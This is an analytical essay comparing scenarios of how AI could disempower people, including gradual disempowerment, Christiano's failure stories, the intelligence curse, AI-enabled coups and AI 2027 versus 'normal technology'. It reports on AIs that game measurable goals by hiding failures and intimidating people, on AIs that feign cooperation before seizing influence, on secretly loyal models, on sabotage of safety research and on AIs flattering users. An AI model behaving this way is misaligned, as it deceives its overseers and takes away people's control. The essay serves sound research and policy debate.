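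Kulveit and colleagues begin with two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. The first is that people steer them openly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. The second is that these systems need people. A company has to pay its workers enough that they turn up, and a government has to keep taxpayers productive and soldiers willing to obey. This puts pressure even on owners and rulers who care little about anyone else. If AI does the work, most of that pressure disappears, and votes and purchases lose some of their influence.

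People influence what firms make mainly by spending their wages. As AI takes over jobs, wages shrink and firms earn more by selling to other firms. A datacenter operator might then outbid a farmer for land and electricity. A flowchart in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces this path from capable AI to widespread use, lost jobs, and finally people who can't afford basic necessities. The paper classifies the risk as unintentional.

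To survive, cultures have had to keep their members alive and productive. A movement that told its followers to stop working would usually have ruined them and died out. If AIs do the followers' work and produce most of what people read and watch, such a movement can grow even if it is bad for everyone in it.

Politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, then how to write them, and eventually what the existing law says. They would still vote, but with little independent basis for voting no. Officials might come to see human decisions as slow, or as a security risk.

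Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse. Companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying and advertising, new laws then favour more automation, and a culture that admires AI makes both seem natural. A firm or country that refuses to automate falls behind its competitors.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the obvious remedy, having the state tax AI companies and give people the money, shifts the burden to the state. People would depend on the government for their whole income when it needed them least. In a later post, *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit complained that people keep moving the problem around in this way. For instance, economists assume that politics will solve it, while people who study politics look to the economy or to culture.

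### Christiano's whimper

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure. A police force, for example, can count complaints but not the crimes it has prevented. An AI that tries enough strategies for reducing complaints will eventually find that hiding failures and intimidating people work better than catching criminals. At first, people notice and choose a better measure. Later the system becomes too complicated for them to do this, so they have to leave it to AI, which also pursues something measurable.

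Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". People do get richer for a while, so educated observers disagree about whether anything has gone wrong. He also describes a "bang", in which some AIs seek influence for its own sake and behave well until people could not recover from many automated systems failing at once. The AIs then stop cooperating, probably during a war or some other crisis. People could also lose control quietly, for example if a general gives an order one day and the machines ignore it.

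In both of Christiano's endings, AIs pursue something other than what people intended. Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that people could lose their influence even if each AI did roughly what its developer wanted.

### States that live on oil

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) focuses on the motives of governments and companies. Rudolf Laine also wrote, as L Rudolf L, *A History of the Future*, a story in which the intelligence curse allows governments to neglect their citizens.

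Suppose a government spends $150,000 educating a child, who then pays $300,000 more in tax as an adult. Even a selfish ruler would build the school. If AI can do that adult's job better and more cheaply, the extra tax falls to zero, and the school stays open only if someone with power wants it to. Drago and Laine use the same reasoning to respond to the claim that parents will always want human teachers, which they accept, but they doubt that anyone will have a reason to pay for the schools.

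Some governments already get much of their money without needing productive citizens. Countries rich in oil or minerals tend to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. The Democratic Republic of Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024.

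But resource wealth doesn't always have this effect. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, each country received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and each had been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to nine in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers want above all to stay in power, so they spend on the public when they think they would be in danger if they didn't.

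This makes the analogy with oil states more worrying. If fear of revolt makes some autocrats generous, robot soldiers and automated surveillance would remove that motive. Oil states also still need people to run the army and the ministries, but AI could replace those people. And oil states have to plan for when the oil runs out, whereas AI won't run out.

Norway is the best counterexample. It has saved more than $300,000 of oil wealth per citizen and remains one of the happiest countries in the world. Drago and Laine cite research which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. This should give rich democracies some comfort. But Norway's government gets only about 30 percent of its revenue from oil, so it still needs its taxpayers, and nobody knows how well its institutions would have held up otherwise.

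### How a company loses its people

Drago and Laine also describe "pyramid replacement", a way a large office-based company might replace its staff. Their scenario begins around 2030 with an AI that does a junior analyst's work better and faster for $10,000 a year.

1. The company hires fewer beginners but doesn't fire anyone.

2. Better AI arrives, entry-level hiring stops, and hiring for the next level up shrinks.

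3. Managers now oversee more AIs than people. They hesitate to dismiss staff until a recession or a bad quarter gives them an excuse, and then the lowest layer goes.

4. Shareholders expect more cuts because competitors are making them, and AI takes over nearly every role.

5. Only the top executives are left, giving directions to a huge number of AIs.

6. The board decides that AI would also do the executives' jobs better, and the company has no human employees.

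Control of the company formally passes to AI at the last step, when the board replaces the executives. In practice, it may pass one step earlier, when the executives are the only people left. This can happen even if the AIs are honest, because the executives no longer have staff who understand the work, so they have to rely on the AIs' reports and can't check them with anyone else.

The board and shareholders are still human, though, and the profits still belong to them. The story shows convincingly how employees could lose their bargaining power, but not how the owners would lose theirs. Drago and Laine call the sixth step their most speculative and think that taste and local knowledge might keep human chief executives useful for years. They also expect regulation, unions and sceptical investors to slow the process.

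### Seizing power with obedient machines

A small group could also use AI to take power deliberately. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analyse this danger in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, and sometimes the soldiers refuse to shoot. A leader whose soldiers and officials were AIs wouldn't need people to cooperate.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could insist on military AIs that obey no one else. Executives at an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to them, and that model could pass its loyalty on to the successors it helps to build. Or a few people could keep the best AI for strategy and hacking to themselves. They recommend training AIs to refuse to help with coups, having outsiders inspect models for hidden loyalties, and giving several institutions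 access to the most powerful systems.

A slow transition could make a coup easier, because by the time anyone attempted one, AIs might already be running much of the army and civil service. A coup could also lead to the kind of AI takeover described in AI 2027. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that people who use AI to seize a country have to trust the AI, and can't easily use other people to keep it under control. A misaligned AI could keep the country for itself.

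### A slow story in which everyone loses

Several accounts from 2025 end with people losing control gradually. *Why do we need social singularity* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises one by Krook, in which people hand decisions over to AI without challenging it, until they pass a tipping point and lose control of society. In the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's 2025 "Perfect Storm" scenario, by contrast, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, unemployment and violations of people's rights each do limited damage but together weaken society until it collapses.

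Davidson doubts the theory but tries to make the best case for it in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which makes his own version more useful here. He asks how everybody, including presidents and the heads of AI companies, could lose control even though no AI is trying to take over.

In his story, about 20 companies build leading AI systems, and hundreds more adapt them for particular customers. The United States, China, Europe and the Middle East all have their own. The AIs don't seek power, but they aren't fully aligned either, and they use some of the resources they manage for their own purposes. Businesses deploy them anyway because the AIs are so productive.

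People then adopt beliefs that excuse what they are doing. Many say nobody has the right to judge an AI that spends part of its budget on something pointless. Some decide that AIs deserve to inherit the world, and others stop caring about anything more than 20 years away.

Sellers find that customers prefer AIs that flatter them. Developers gradually cut back research into what people are losing, because the results would make them look bad, and eventually stop offering AI that is truthful about it. Governments tell themselves that they have to deploy more AI to compete. A minority sees what is happening, but most people treat its warnings as insults. To stay in business, people have to use superintelligent AIs that pass on less than 1 percent of the value they create and keep the rest for their own ends.

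Leaders could still work together to stop people from losing power, but they would need to trust each other's AIs. To tell whether a second country's AI will keep an agreement, the first country's AI has to inspect its code and training data. The second country refuses because the inspecting AI might pass on that country's secrets. In this scenario, everyone could survive and people would still have almost no say in what happens to the rest of the universe.

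People seem to lose power decisively when developers stop offering AI that tells the truth about this one subject. Until then, anyone could ask an AI what was going on and get a reliable answer. Afterwards, people still own companies and hold elections, but they no longer know enough to use them to save themselves.

Davidson found the story more coherent than he had expected, but still unlikely. Radical cultural change often happens because older generations die, and he expects people to live much longer by then. He also thinks that an AI trained to be truthful wherever people can check it might well be truthful elsewhere.

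### Would property, votes and honest advisers protect people?

Davidson's main objection is that people who stop earning wages still own things. If AIs own nothing, all the income from their work goes to the people who own them. If AIs earn wages, competition between copies could push those wages down to the cost of running the hardware, and governments could tax whatever was left. He also suggests that the state use taxes on AI to give everyone a sum of money that they must invest, spending only the returns. People would then have an income that didn't depend on a new political decision every year.

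His proposal answers only part of Kulveit's point about relying on the state. Shares are valuable only while courts enforce the owner's rights, and a government that no longer feared its citizens could change the law. Christiano had also imagined investors who still own profitable companies but whose advisers trick them into thinking their money is achieving something, though that danger comes from misaligned AI.

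One reader of Kulveit's post pointed out that modern economies already support many people who don't work. Another replied that workers care about their relatives, though history also includes genocides of people whom rulers considered useless. Pensioners, for example, vote alongside children and grandchildren whose work the country needs. In a fully automated economy, nobody would have working relatives to speak up for them, so the comparison isn't very close.

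Votes have a similar weakness, because they count only if officials and soldiers carry out the result. An AI army trained to obey the constitution might be harder to turn against an elected parliament than human soldiers are, while one trained to obey the president would be easier to turn. Countries would need to choose between these while officials and soldiers still carry out election results.

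Competition might also protect people. Davidson expects those who let AI exploit them to do visibly badly and lose status, while others copy the people who are thriving. Companies that sell honest AI could therefore win customers. This protection works best against harms that show up quickly in one person's life, such as an addiction to an AI companion, and much less well against a slow loss of political power. An individual who refuses to use the more productive AI bears the full disadvantage of refusing but prevents almost none of that loss.

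Davidson argues that the rulers themselves would be safe. He finds it hard to see how the American and Chinese presidents and a few chief executives could lose control if they had truthful AI advisers, because they would know what was coming and would be few enough to make a deal. But knowing about a risk doesn't always stop people from taking it. He mentions that each group might accept an extra 1 percent chance of disaster in return for a 5 percent gain in status. If 20 groups each made that trade once, and the risks were independent, the total chance of disaster would be about 18 percent (1 − 0.99^20). The groups couldn't all rise in status relative to one another, so most would have taken the risk for nothing. Davidson thinks people with very long and pleasant lives ahead of them would mostly refuse the trade.

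He concludes that the convincing versions of the theory either need misaligned AI or end with a few people holding all the power. He guesses that every human losing control despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either of these. He also doubts that AIs could stay slightly misaligned for long, because companies would set millions of them to work on alignment. The AIs would then either make real progress or be misaligned enough to sabotage the work, which is the danger in AI 2027. He allows that they might instead just not try hard enough.

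Part of this dispute is about what "aligned" means. In one common sense, an AI is aligned if it does what its developer wants, but such an AI may still flatter its users or help its owner dodge taxes. Billions of these AIs could each serve their owners well and together produce a world that hardly anyone would have chosen. If "aligned" instead means looking after everybody's long-term interests, then gradual disempowerment requires misaligned AI almost by definition.

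Davidson's argument about rulers is more convincing. Kulveit and colleagues explain why institutions would stop needing ordinary people, but they give much less reason to think that the people in charge would be unable to save themselves. Their argument about everyone else still holds, and Davidson accepts most of it. He agrees that market competition alone could concentrate power among very few people, without a coup or anyone breaking the law. It would matter little to most of the world's population that a few dozen humans still had control.

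### Would people notice and push back?

Davidson also suggests leaving much of this problem for later, because people would have time to understand a gradual danger and could use AI to help them respond. Jedlička makes a related objection from sociology. In the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback loop makes things worse, and societies move towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička finds this implausible because people act on what they expect, as when depositors who fear that a bank will fail rush to withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Strikes, bans or political violence over AI could therefore begin well before AI can do most jobs.

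It is fair to object that people would resist, but their resistance might fail. Christiano expected popular movements for reform but thought they would be badly aimed, since nobody would understand the system well enough to fix it. Countries that did slow down would fall behind economically and militarily. Timing also matters, because a general strike threatens a government only while the economy depends on the strikers. If people wait until the loss of power is obvious, they may no longer be able to reverse it. Serious unrest could even speed up that loss by giving rulers a reason to replace human police with machines.

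Matthew Barnett, who expects broad automation to transform the economy, questions whether a peaceful loss of power would be bad. In a comment on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, he compared humans to the aristocracy, which lost influence during the Industrial Revolution without most people seeing that as a tragedy.

People could lose influence while becoming richer. Suppose they control 95 percent of the world's wealth and AIs effectively control the rest. If people's wealth grows by 20 percent a year and the AIs' by 30 percent, after 50 years people are about 9,100 times as rich but control only 26 percent of the total. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the AIs do with the other 74 percent and whether they keep respecting people's property. When aristocrats lost power, they lost it to other humans who had much the same needs and lived under the same laws, but nobody can be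 sure that the same would be true of AIs.

### What the labour share can show

There is little evidence that people are already losing power in this way. An obvious measure is labour's share of national income, the part that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital. Kulveit and colleagues say it has been about 60 percent in the United States for more than a century.

A fall in workers' share of income would fit the theory, but it would be weak evidence, because the share can fall while workers' pay rises. If pay starts at 60 percent of total income and grows by 2 percent while total income grows by 4 percent, the share drops to about 58.8 percent. An AI boom could lower the share without replacing any workers if chip companies earn enormous profits while their customers are still learning to use the chips.

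More importantly, the theory is about influence, and pay is a poor measure of it. In *A History of the Future*, many office workers keep their salaries for approving what AIs have already done. The labour share in that world might be high even though employers no longer need the workers. People could also keep plenty of influence while the labour share fell, if they owned most of the companies through pension funds and still controlled their government.

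Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money, which is closer to what the theory is about. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil provides about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies supplied a share as large as oil does in Saudi Arabia, governments would have much less financial reason to care whether their citizens could work. This would show only that the motive had weakened. Showing that governments were acting on it would take other evidence, such as police forces that no longer needed human officers or cuts to schools.

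## Which assumptions separate the fast stories from the slow ones?

AI 2027 has both a fast takeoff and a hostile AI, while gradual disempowerment requires neither. The other accounts share some of AI 2027's assumptions and reject the rest. In the table, "broad automation" refers to Erdil and Barnett's view, and "defensive acceleration" refers to Buterin's position in his reply to AI 2027.

| Assumption | AI 2027 | Normal technology | Broad automation | Defensive acceleration | Gradual disempowerment |
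|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does automated research speed itself up? | Yes, enormously | Perhaps, but obstacles outside the laboratory limit the effect | Not for long, because chips for experiments run short | Yes, for the sake of argument | It doesn't have to |
| How far does one project lead? | By months, which come to equal years of progress | By months, which matter little | Not far, because growth needs thousands of firms | Not far enough to defeat everyone's defences | No leader is necessary |
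| How fast do institutions adopt AI? | Within about two years | Over decades | Quickly, once AI can do the jobs | Fast enough to install defences | Fast or slowly, until they depend on it |
| Does attack or defence gain more? | Attack | Defence, if societies invest in it | No position | Defence, under certain conditions | It matters little, since nobody has to attack |
| Is AI aligned? | No, and it hides this | Not reliably, but control is enough | No position | The strongest AI may not be | Perhaps roughly, with its developers' wishes |
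| How do governments react? | They race | They regulate and adapt | They have years to respond to job losses | They avoid depending on one supplier | They need their citizens less and less |

Even if Erdil and Barnett are right about growth under broad automation, people could still lose control to misaligned AI a few decades from now. Proof that AI research can't cause runaway progress would only slightly weaken the case for gradual disempowerment, because people could hand over their institutions to AI that improves at an ordinary pace.

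### Changing one assumption at a time

If ordinary firms in AI 2027's race ending adopted AI as slowly as factories adopted electricity, with everything else the same, wages and growth would change years later than in the story, but Agent-4 could still appear in September 2027. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 and the full version of Agent-3 for its own use, and the research comes before wide adoption. In Astral Codex Ten's summary of the plot, superintelligence arrives by early 2028 and AI has automated most of the economy by about 2029.

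Slow adoption might delay the laboratory a little by reducing its revenue. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 and spends $40 billion on computing. If weak demand halved its revenue, the shortfall would grow from $5 billion to $22.5 billion. Investors might be more willing to cover that shortfall if they expected superintelligence than if they were waiting for customers.

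Slow diffusion would matter more if governments and armies were slow too. Weinberg's *Is runaway AI coming in years or decades?* reduces the dispute about timing to two assumptions, one about AI speeding up its own research and the other about it gaining enough control of the physical world to transform the economy. In AI 2027, both superpowers overcome the physical obstacles by setting up special economic zones where robot factories avoid the usual red tape. Without these zones and military contracts, a superintelligence would have few machines to act with. One of Weinberg's readers doubted that a lack of machines would protect anyone for long, because presidents and chief executives can do most of their work online.

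Slow adoption could even make a takeover harder to prevent. In the story, job losses help turn voters and legislators against AI. If hardly anyone had lost a job, governments would feel less pressure to look into what OpenBrain was doing.

Next, suppose that AI stops speeding up research after March 2027, when OpenBrain gets its superhuman coder. In AI 2027, algorithmic progress is four times as fast as normal from March, ten times from June, 25 times in August and 50 times in September. If it stays at 50 times until superintelligence arrives in December, the company makes 207 months of ordinary algorithmic progress in nine months (3 × 4 + 2 × 10 + 25 + 3 × 50). AI 2027 assumes that algorithms normally supply about half of AI progress and growing computing power the other half. Computing power keeps growing at its normal rate, so the nine months produce about as much overall progress as 108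 months at the normal pace ((207 + 9) ÷ 2), or nine years. Without the speed-up, superintelligence would arrive in about March 2036.

This is a rough estimate. The real date might be later, because ideas get harder to find and spending on chips can't grow at the same rate forever. A partial bottleneck of the kind Erdil describes would make it earlier. But the delay is much shorter than the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. To move from 2036 to their view, one must also doubt that a laboratory could build such an AI without long experience of using it in the real world. Second Thoughts mentions that people who expect fast progress could reply that an AI with superhuman coding skills may have learned general skills that let it master other work quickly. Whether skills carry over in this way may matter as much as the speed of research.

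If several companies had AIs as good as Agent-4, the dates in AI 2027 would hardly change. OpenBrain has about 20 percent of the world's AI computing power in August 2027, and American companies together have 70 percent. Five equal American projects would have 14 percent each, so each would be somewhat slower than OpenBrain. The ending could be very different if at least one of the AIs were trustworthy and Buterin's other preconditions held. If all the AIs were misaligned, they might make a bargain like the one between the American and Chinese AIs in the race ending. More rivals would also make it harder to pause. OpenBrain's committee already hesitates to do so because one competitor is two months behind.

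Better defences wouldn't change the dates either. If clean air and fast testing made a biological attack too risky, most people would survive 2030. But by then officials would have been relying on the AI's advice for two years, and it would have robot factories and a role in the military, so it could keep governing the survivors.

If Agent-4 had the goals its makers intended, superintelligence would still arrive in 2027, and the struggle would be over who gives it orders. AI 2027 also discusses a smaller change, to how the AIs reason. From Agent-3 onwards, the AIs in the scenario reason in long strings of numbers that people can't read. AI 2027 says that if the AIs that first automate research still reason mostly in honest English, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story will be "importantly different and more optimistic".

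Governments could make the dates earlier or later. In *AI 2027*, the White House makes plans to seize other companies' datacenters if America's lead is in danger, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 percent. In the same team's *AI 2040*, the United States and China instead agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify compliance. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast episode about the plan, write that economic growth would still roughly double every year during the slowdown. According to Axios, the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries, which changes *AI 2027*'s assumption of a single leader.

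### Speed and outcome

The assumptions about research and adoption mostly determine when things happen, while those about alignment, defence and the number of leading projects mostly determine who is in control afterwards. Government policy affects both the timing and who ends up in control.

A fast story can therefore end fairly well for most people, as in AI 2027's slowdown ending, and a slow one can end badly, as in *A History of the Future*. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues, against Narayanan and Kapoor, that a transformation can be slow and still be unlike any earlier one.

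Speed affects the outcome indirectly, because a slower transition leaves people more time to find out whether AI is aligned and to build defences, but they have to use it. Second Thoughts reduces the normal technology view to one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that there is no fast path to AI general and intelligent enough to break the pattern of earlier technologies. The choice is to keep people supervising AI and not to neglect other safety measures, even when giving AI more freedom is tempting. If the prediction came true but people made the wrong choice, they would lose control slowly.

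theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the whole debate comes down to whether AI can do everything people can do, only better. If it can, AI will also take any new jobs it creates, as Korinek and Suh argue too. People would keep only the small market for things that buyers want a human to have made.

This is a good argument about where the job market would end up, but it doesn't show how soon that would happen. Licensing an AI that is better than a doctor may still take years. The argument also doesn't show whether people would control the AIs that did all the work, so it can't settle the debate about takeover.

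### Can the two worldviews be mixed?

Narayanan and Kapoor think it is surprisingly hard to find a position between AI 2027 and normal technology, though many people want one. Their September 2025 guide on AI as Normal Technology describes a worldview as a set of assumptions, vocabulary and ways of interpreting evidence that reinforce one another. Someone who picks parts from both might end up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They add that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

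Some combinations of assumptions don't fit together. It would be odd to expect AI that can learn any job as well as the best people by 2030 and also expect firms to need decades to redesign their work around its weaknesses. Laws might keep such an AI out of some jobs, but it would have few weaknesses to work around. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in the joint statement by Lifland and colleagues, agreeing that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the normal technology view will have failed or stopped being useful.

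The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, also links its assumptions but draws the opposite conclusion. In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, it predicted that AI would begin improving itself within two to ten years and become capable enough to make their claims about AI's limits irrelevant. Each side's reason for linking the assumptions depends on whether extremely capable AI is possible soon.

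Mixed positions are much easier to defend below that level. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves allow that readers can accept their economic argument without their safety argument. Narayanan also said in his July 2026 keynote that self-improvement, economic transformation and superintelligence don't imply one another. If he was right, people can consistently expect some of them without the others, which is hard to reconcile with the warning about a hodgepodge.

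Derek Thompson holds one such mixed position. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), he wrote that the evidence on jobs seemed to fit the normal technology view. Three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even for radiologists, whose jobs had looked vulnerable. He then asked what would happen if the view was wrong, and mentioned that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had put the chance of recursive self-improvement by 2028 at 60 percent.

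In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan respond to Thompson. They report that he worries about misuse partly because AI can develop dangerous abilities its developers didn't expect, and that he thinks this could justify banning the release of some models. They object that such bans target harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burden companies rather than attackers, and often bypass ordinary lawmaking.

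Thompson's worry about misuse is compatible with his view of jobs, since slow adoption doesn't hold attackers back. His worry about self-improvement is harder to reconcile with that view, because if AI began to improve itself by 2028, today's employment figures would be of little use for predicting the 2030s. He can hold both views if he expects jobs to change slowly only until AI starts improving itself.

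Even the AI 2027 team has a mixed view of this kind. In the joint statement, they agree that AI will broadly be a normal technology before strong AGI, although they think it might stop being one somewhat earlier. A person could accept Narayanan and Kapoor's account of the next ten years and AI 2027's account of what follows. This position is coherent as long as it includes some idea of what would end the normal period.

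Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people can't choose assumptions about how capable AI will soon become independently of assumptions about how long outside obstacles will last. But someone can accept their economics without accepting their optimism about safety, so they are wrong if they mean to rule that out.

### What would count as evidence?

Certain observations would make each assumption more or less believable. None would be decisive, but each would be hard for one side to explain.

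| Assumption | Would favour AI 2027 | Would favour its critics |
|---|---|---|
| Research feedback | Progress keeps accelerating for years while computing power for experiments grows at its old rate | Companies run many times more AI researchers, but progress returns to its old speed |
| One project's lead | A company's private model stays unmatched for more than a year | Rivals match each new private model within weeks |
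| Adoption | Large firms hand whole departments to AI within months, with little reorganisation | AI that works reliably stays marginal in most firms for ten years |
| Attack and defence | Attackers cripple well-maintained systems whose defenders had the same AI first | Damage from attacks falls although anyone can download strong models |
| Alignment | Investigators catch a model that passed its safety tests sabotaging safety research | Auditors keep finding hidden goals that other researchers planted, even in much stronger models |
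| Governments | Officials see serious signs of misalignment and order the company to continue | The United States and China let each other inspect their datacenters |

The row on adoption applies only if AI works reliably, because otherwise slow adoption might only mean that the AI isn't good enough. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly say that disappointment with GPT-5 was no reason to move towards the normal technology view, and that a breakthrough the next day would have been no reason to abandon it, because their claim is about what happens after a capability exists. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into a system that warns when agents become capable enough to transform work in a particular field. If agents reached that level and firms still changed slowly, the evidence for their view would be much stronger than it is now.

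Catching one capable model in deliberate sabotage would show that hidden misalignment can happen, but years without such a case could mean either that models are aligned or that they are good at hiding misalignment. The critics' side of the alignment row therefore needs a test in which researchers plant the hidden goal themselves and know what the auditors should find. But a planted goal might be easier to find than one that developed during ordinary training.

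## Do competing scenarios help people find what they disagree about?

Evidence can settle a dispute only if both sides agree beforehand on what it would mean, so they need to know exactly where they disagree. Since AI 2027 came out, people have tried to find their points of disagreement by writing scenarios with two endings, writing rival scenarios, debating in public and drafting a text together.

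### Branches, rival stories and debates

A story with two endings lets readers see what a single decision changes, because everything before the branch is the same. AI 2027 branches when the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios and *Europe 2031* also branch.

AI 2027's comparison is less controlled than an experiment because the slowdown ending depends on more than the vote. For example, researchers also have to solve alignment within months. Comparing the endings also doesn't help readers who reject something that happens before the branch. Someone who doubts that AI will match the best coders by March 2027 will find both endings equally unconvincing.

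Rival stories can differ from the start, so a reader who simply compares *A History of the Future* with AI 2027 sees dozens of differences and can't easily tell which ones matter. Because L Rudolf L had written down what happens each year in the story, Kokotajlo could trace much of their disagreement to one claim, that AIs would take many years to learn good research judgement. But finding that claim took an expert questioning the author. A story can also miss the disputed point, as Shanzson's timeline did by having regulation save the world instead of defensive technology.

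Debates let people ask such questions directly. dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology* describes a debate between Lifland and Kapoor on May 6, 2025, organised by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Lifland conceded that Kapoor's slower future was plausible, and both wanted more openness about what models can do and a government better prepared for shocks such as job losses. They disagreed about who would check AI's work. Kapoor expected people to keep doing this, while Lifland thought AIs would soon do it better. Finding this specific disagreement is more useful than learning that one of them expects faster change.

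Narayanan and Kapoor would also rather talk than exchange essays. In their September 2025 guide to AI as Normal Technology, they wrote that they had taken part in eight to ten moderated conversations in the previous year. Participants can ask basic questions because they know someone will edit the recording before the public hears it.

### How the rivals came to write together

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automating AI research. Larsen from the AI 2027 team attended, as did Kapoor and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

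Carlini then brought the two teams together and wrote a first draft based on conversations with them at CSET, at a conference called the Curve and elsewhere. The others rewrote it several times until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk published the result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, on November 12, 2025. Having someone from neither team write the first draft probably helped, since neither side had to start from the other's vocabulary.

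The statement includes some predictions for the rest of the decade, followed by policy recommendations. Both teams want AI developers to publish their safety measures and submit to independent audits. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models, and they want governments to employ people who understand AI well enough to follow what the companies are doing. On other subjects, the teams agree about what to do now but not about what comes later.

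| Subject | What both teams accept | Where they still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, so people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned | Whether other forms of control would still work on AI far more capable than people |
| Critical systems | Today's AI should not control nuclear weapons, datacenters, technology companies or government decisions on its own | Whether people might safely hand over such decisions later; the AI 2027 team thinks this might make sense once there is rigorous proof of safety |
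| Spread of AI | It is generally good, partly because defenders learn to use AI | What happens to people's jobs after strong AGI |
| Secret self-improvement | It would be dangerous, and governments should watch for it | Whether it would lead to an intelligence explosion or run into bottlenecks outside the laboratory |

A government could adopt these measures without deciding which team is right, but nearly all of them have fairly small downsides under either view. The statement contains nothing comparable to the ten-year delay in *AI 2040*. A policy with such large downsides makes sense only if the fast story is reasonably likely, so the teams agree least on the kind of policy for which a government would most need to know which team is right.

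### Why agreeing about the next few years settles little

Evidence favours one view over another only when the two predict different things. Suppose a reader thinks the slow view is nine times as likely as the fast one. If an event is equally likely under both views, seeing it happen doesn't change those odds. If it has a 60 percent chance under the fast view and a 50 percent chance under the slow view, seeing it multiplies the odds in favour of the fast view by only 1.2. To end up thinking the fast view is nine times as likely as the slow one, the reader would have to see 25 independent events like this, all favouring the fast view, because the odds have to change by a factor of 81 and 1.2^25 is about 95.

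The two teams expect much the same world until shortly before strong AGI, so most news from these years can't be evidence for one view over the other. In AI 2027, only seven months pass between the first superhuman coder and the committee's vote. If the clearest evidence arrives in a period that short, people will have very little time to act on it.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), CSET's own report on the workshop, describes a second difficulty. People with strong views fell into two groups, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced AI and the other expecting slower progress that levels off earlier. The two groups often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works, four of which the report describes.

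1. In an explosion, AI does more and more of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next. Productivity rises tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold.

2. In a fizzle, AI also does more and more of the research, but the results are too small to keep the process going.

3. In the picture named after Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, the tasks that AI can't do limit the whole process, as in Narayanan's account of software engineering.

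4. In the expanding pie, progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

METR's later estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled is compatible with all four. For example, the doubling could be close to the limit set by Amdahl's law, or it could be an early stage of an explosion.

Each group can also explain away surprises. If AI is bad at using a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress take this as a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expect fast progress blame the software that connects the model to the screen. If AI automates many research tasks, one group expects the rest to follow, and the other replies that the automated tasks were unusually easy to define and check. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not settle the argument in advance.

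They still want companies to report more. Useful figures would include how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, how often an AI would deserve to be first author of an improvement, and how long a company uses its best model before releasing it. These would be more informative if each group said beforehand which values would change its mind, because it would then be much harder to explain away a surprise.

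### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

The most careful attempt to find the cruxes of the dispute about AI risk was an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023, two years before AI 2027 was published. In an adversarial collaboration, scientists on opposing sides design decisive tests together, as *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues) explains. Nobody can test in advance what AI will do by 2100, so the institute asked participants to find questions that events would answer by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most.

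*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

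These are the two groups' median answers. "Existential catastrophe" meant human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| | Sceptics | Worried group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that by 2100 AI outperforms people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of thought | 90% | 88% |
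| Chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

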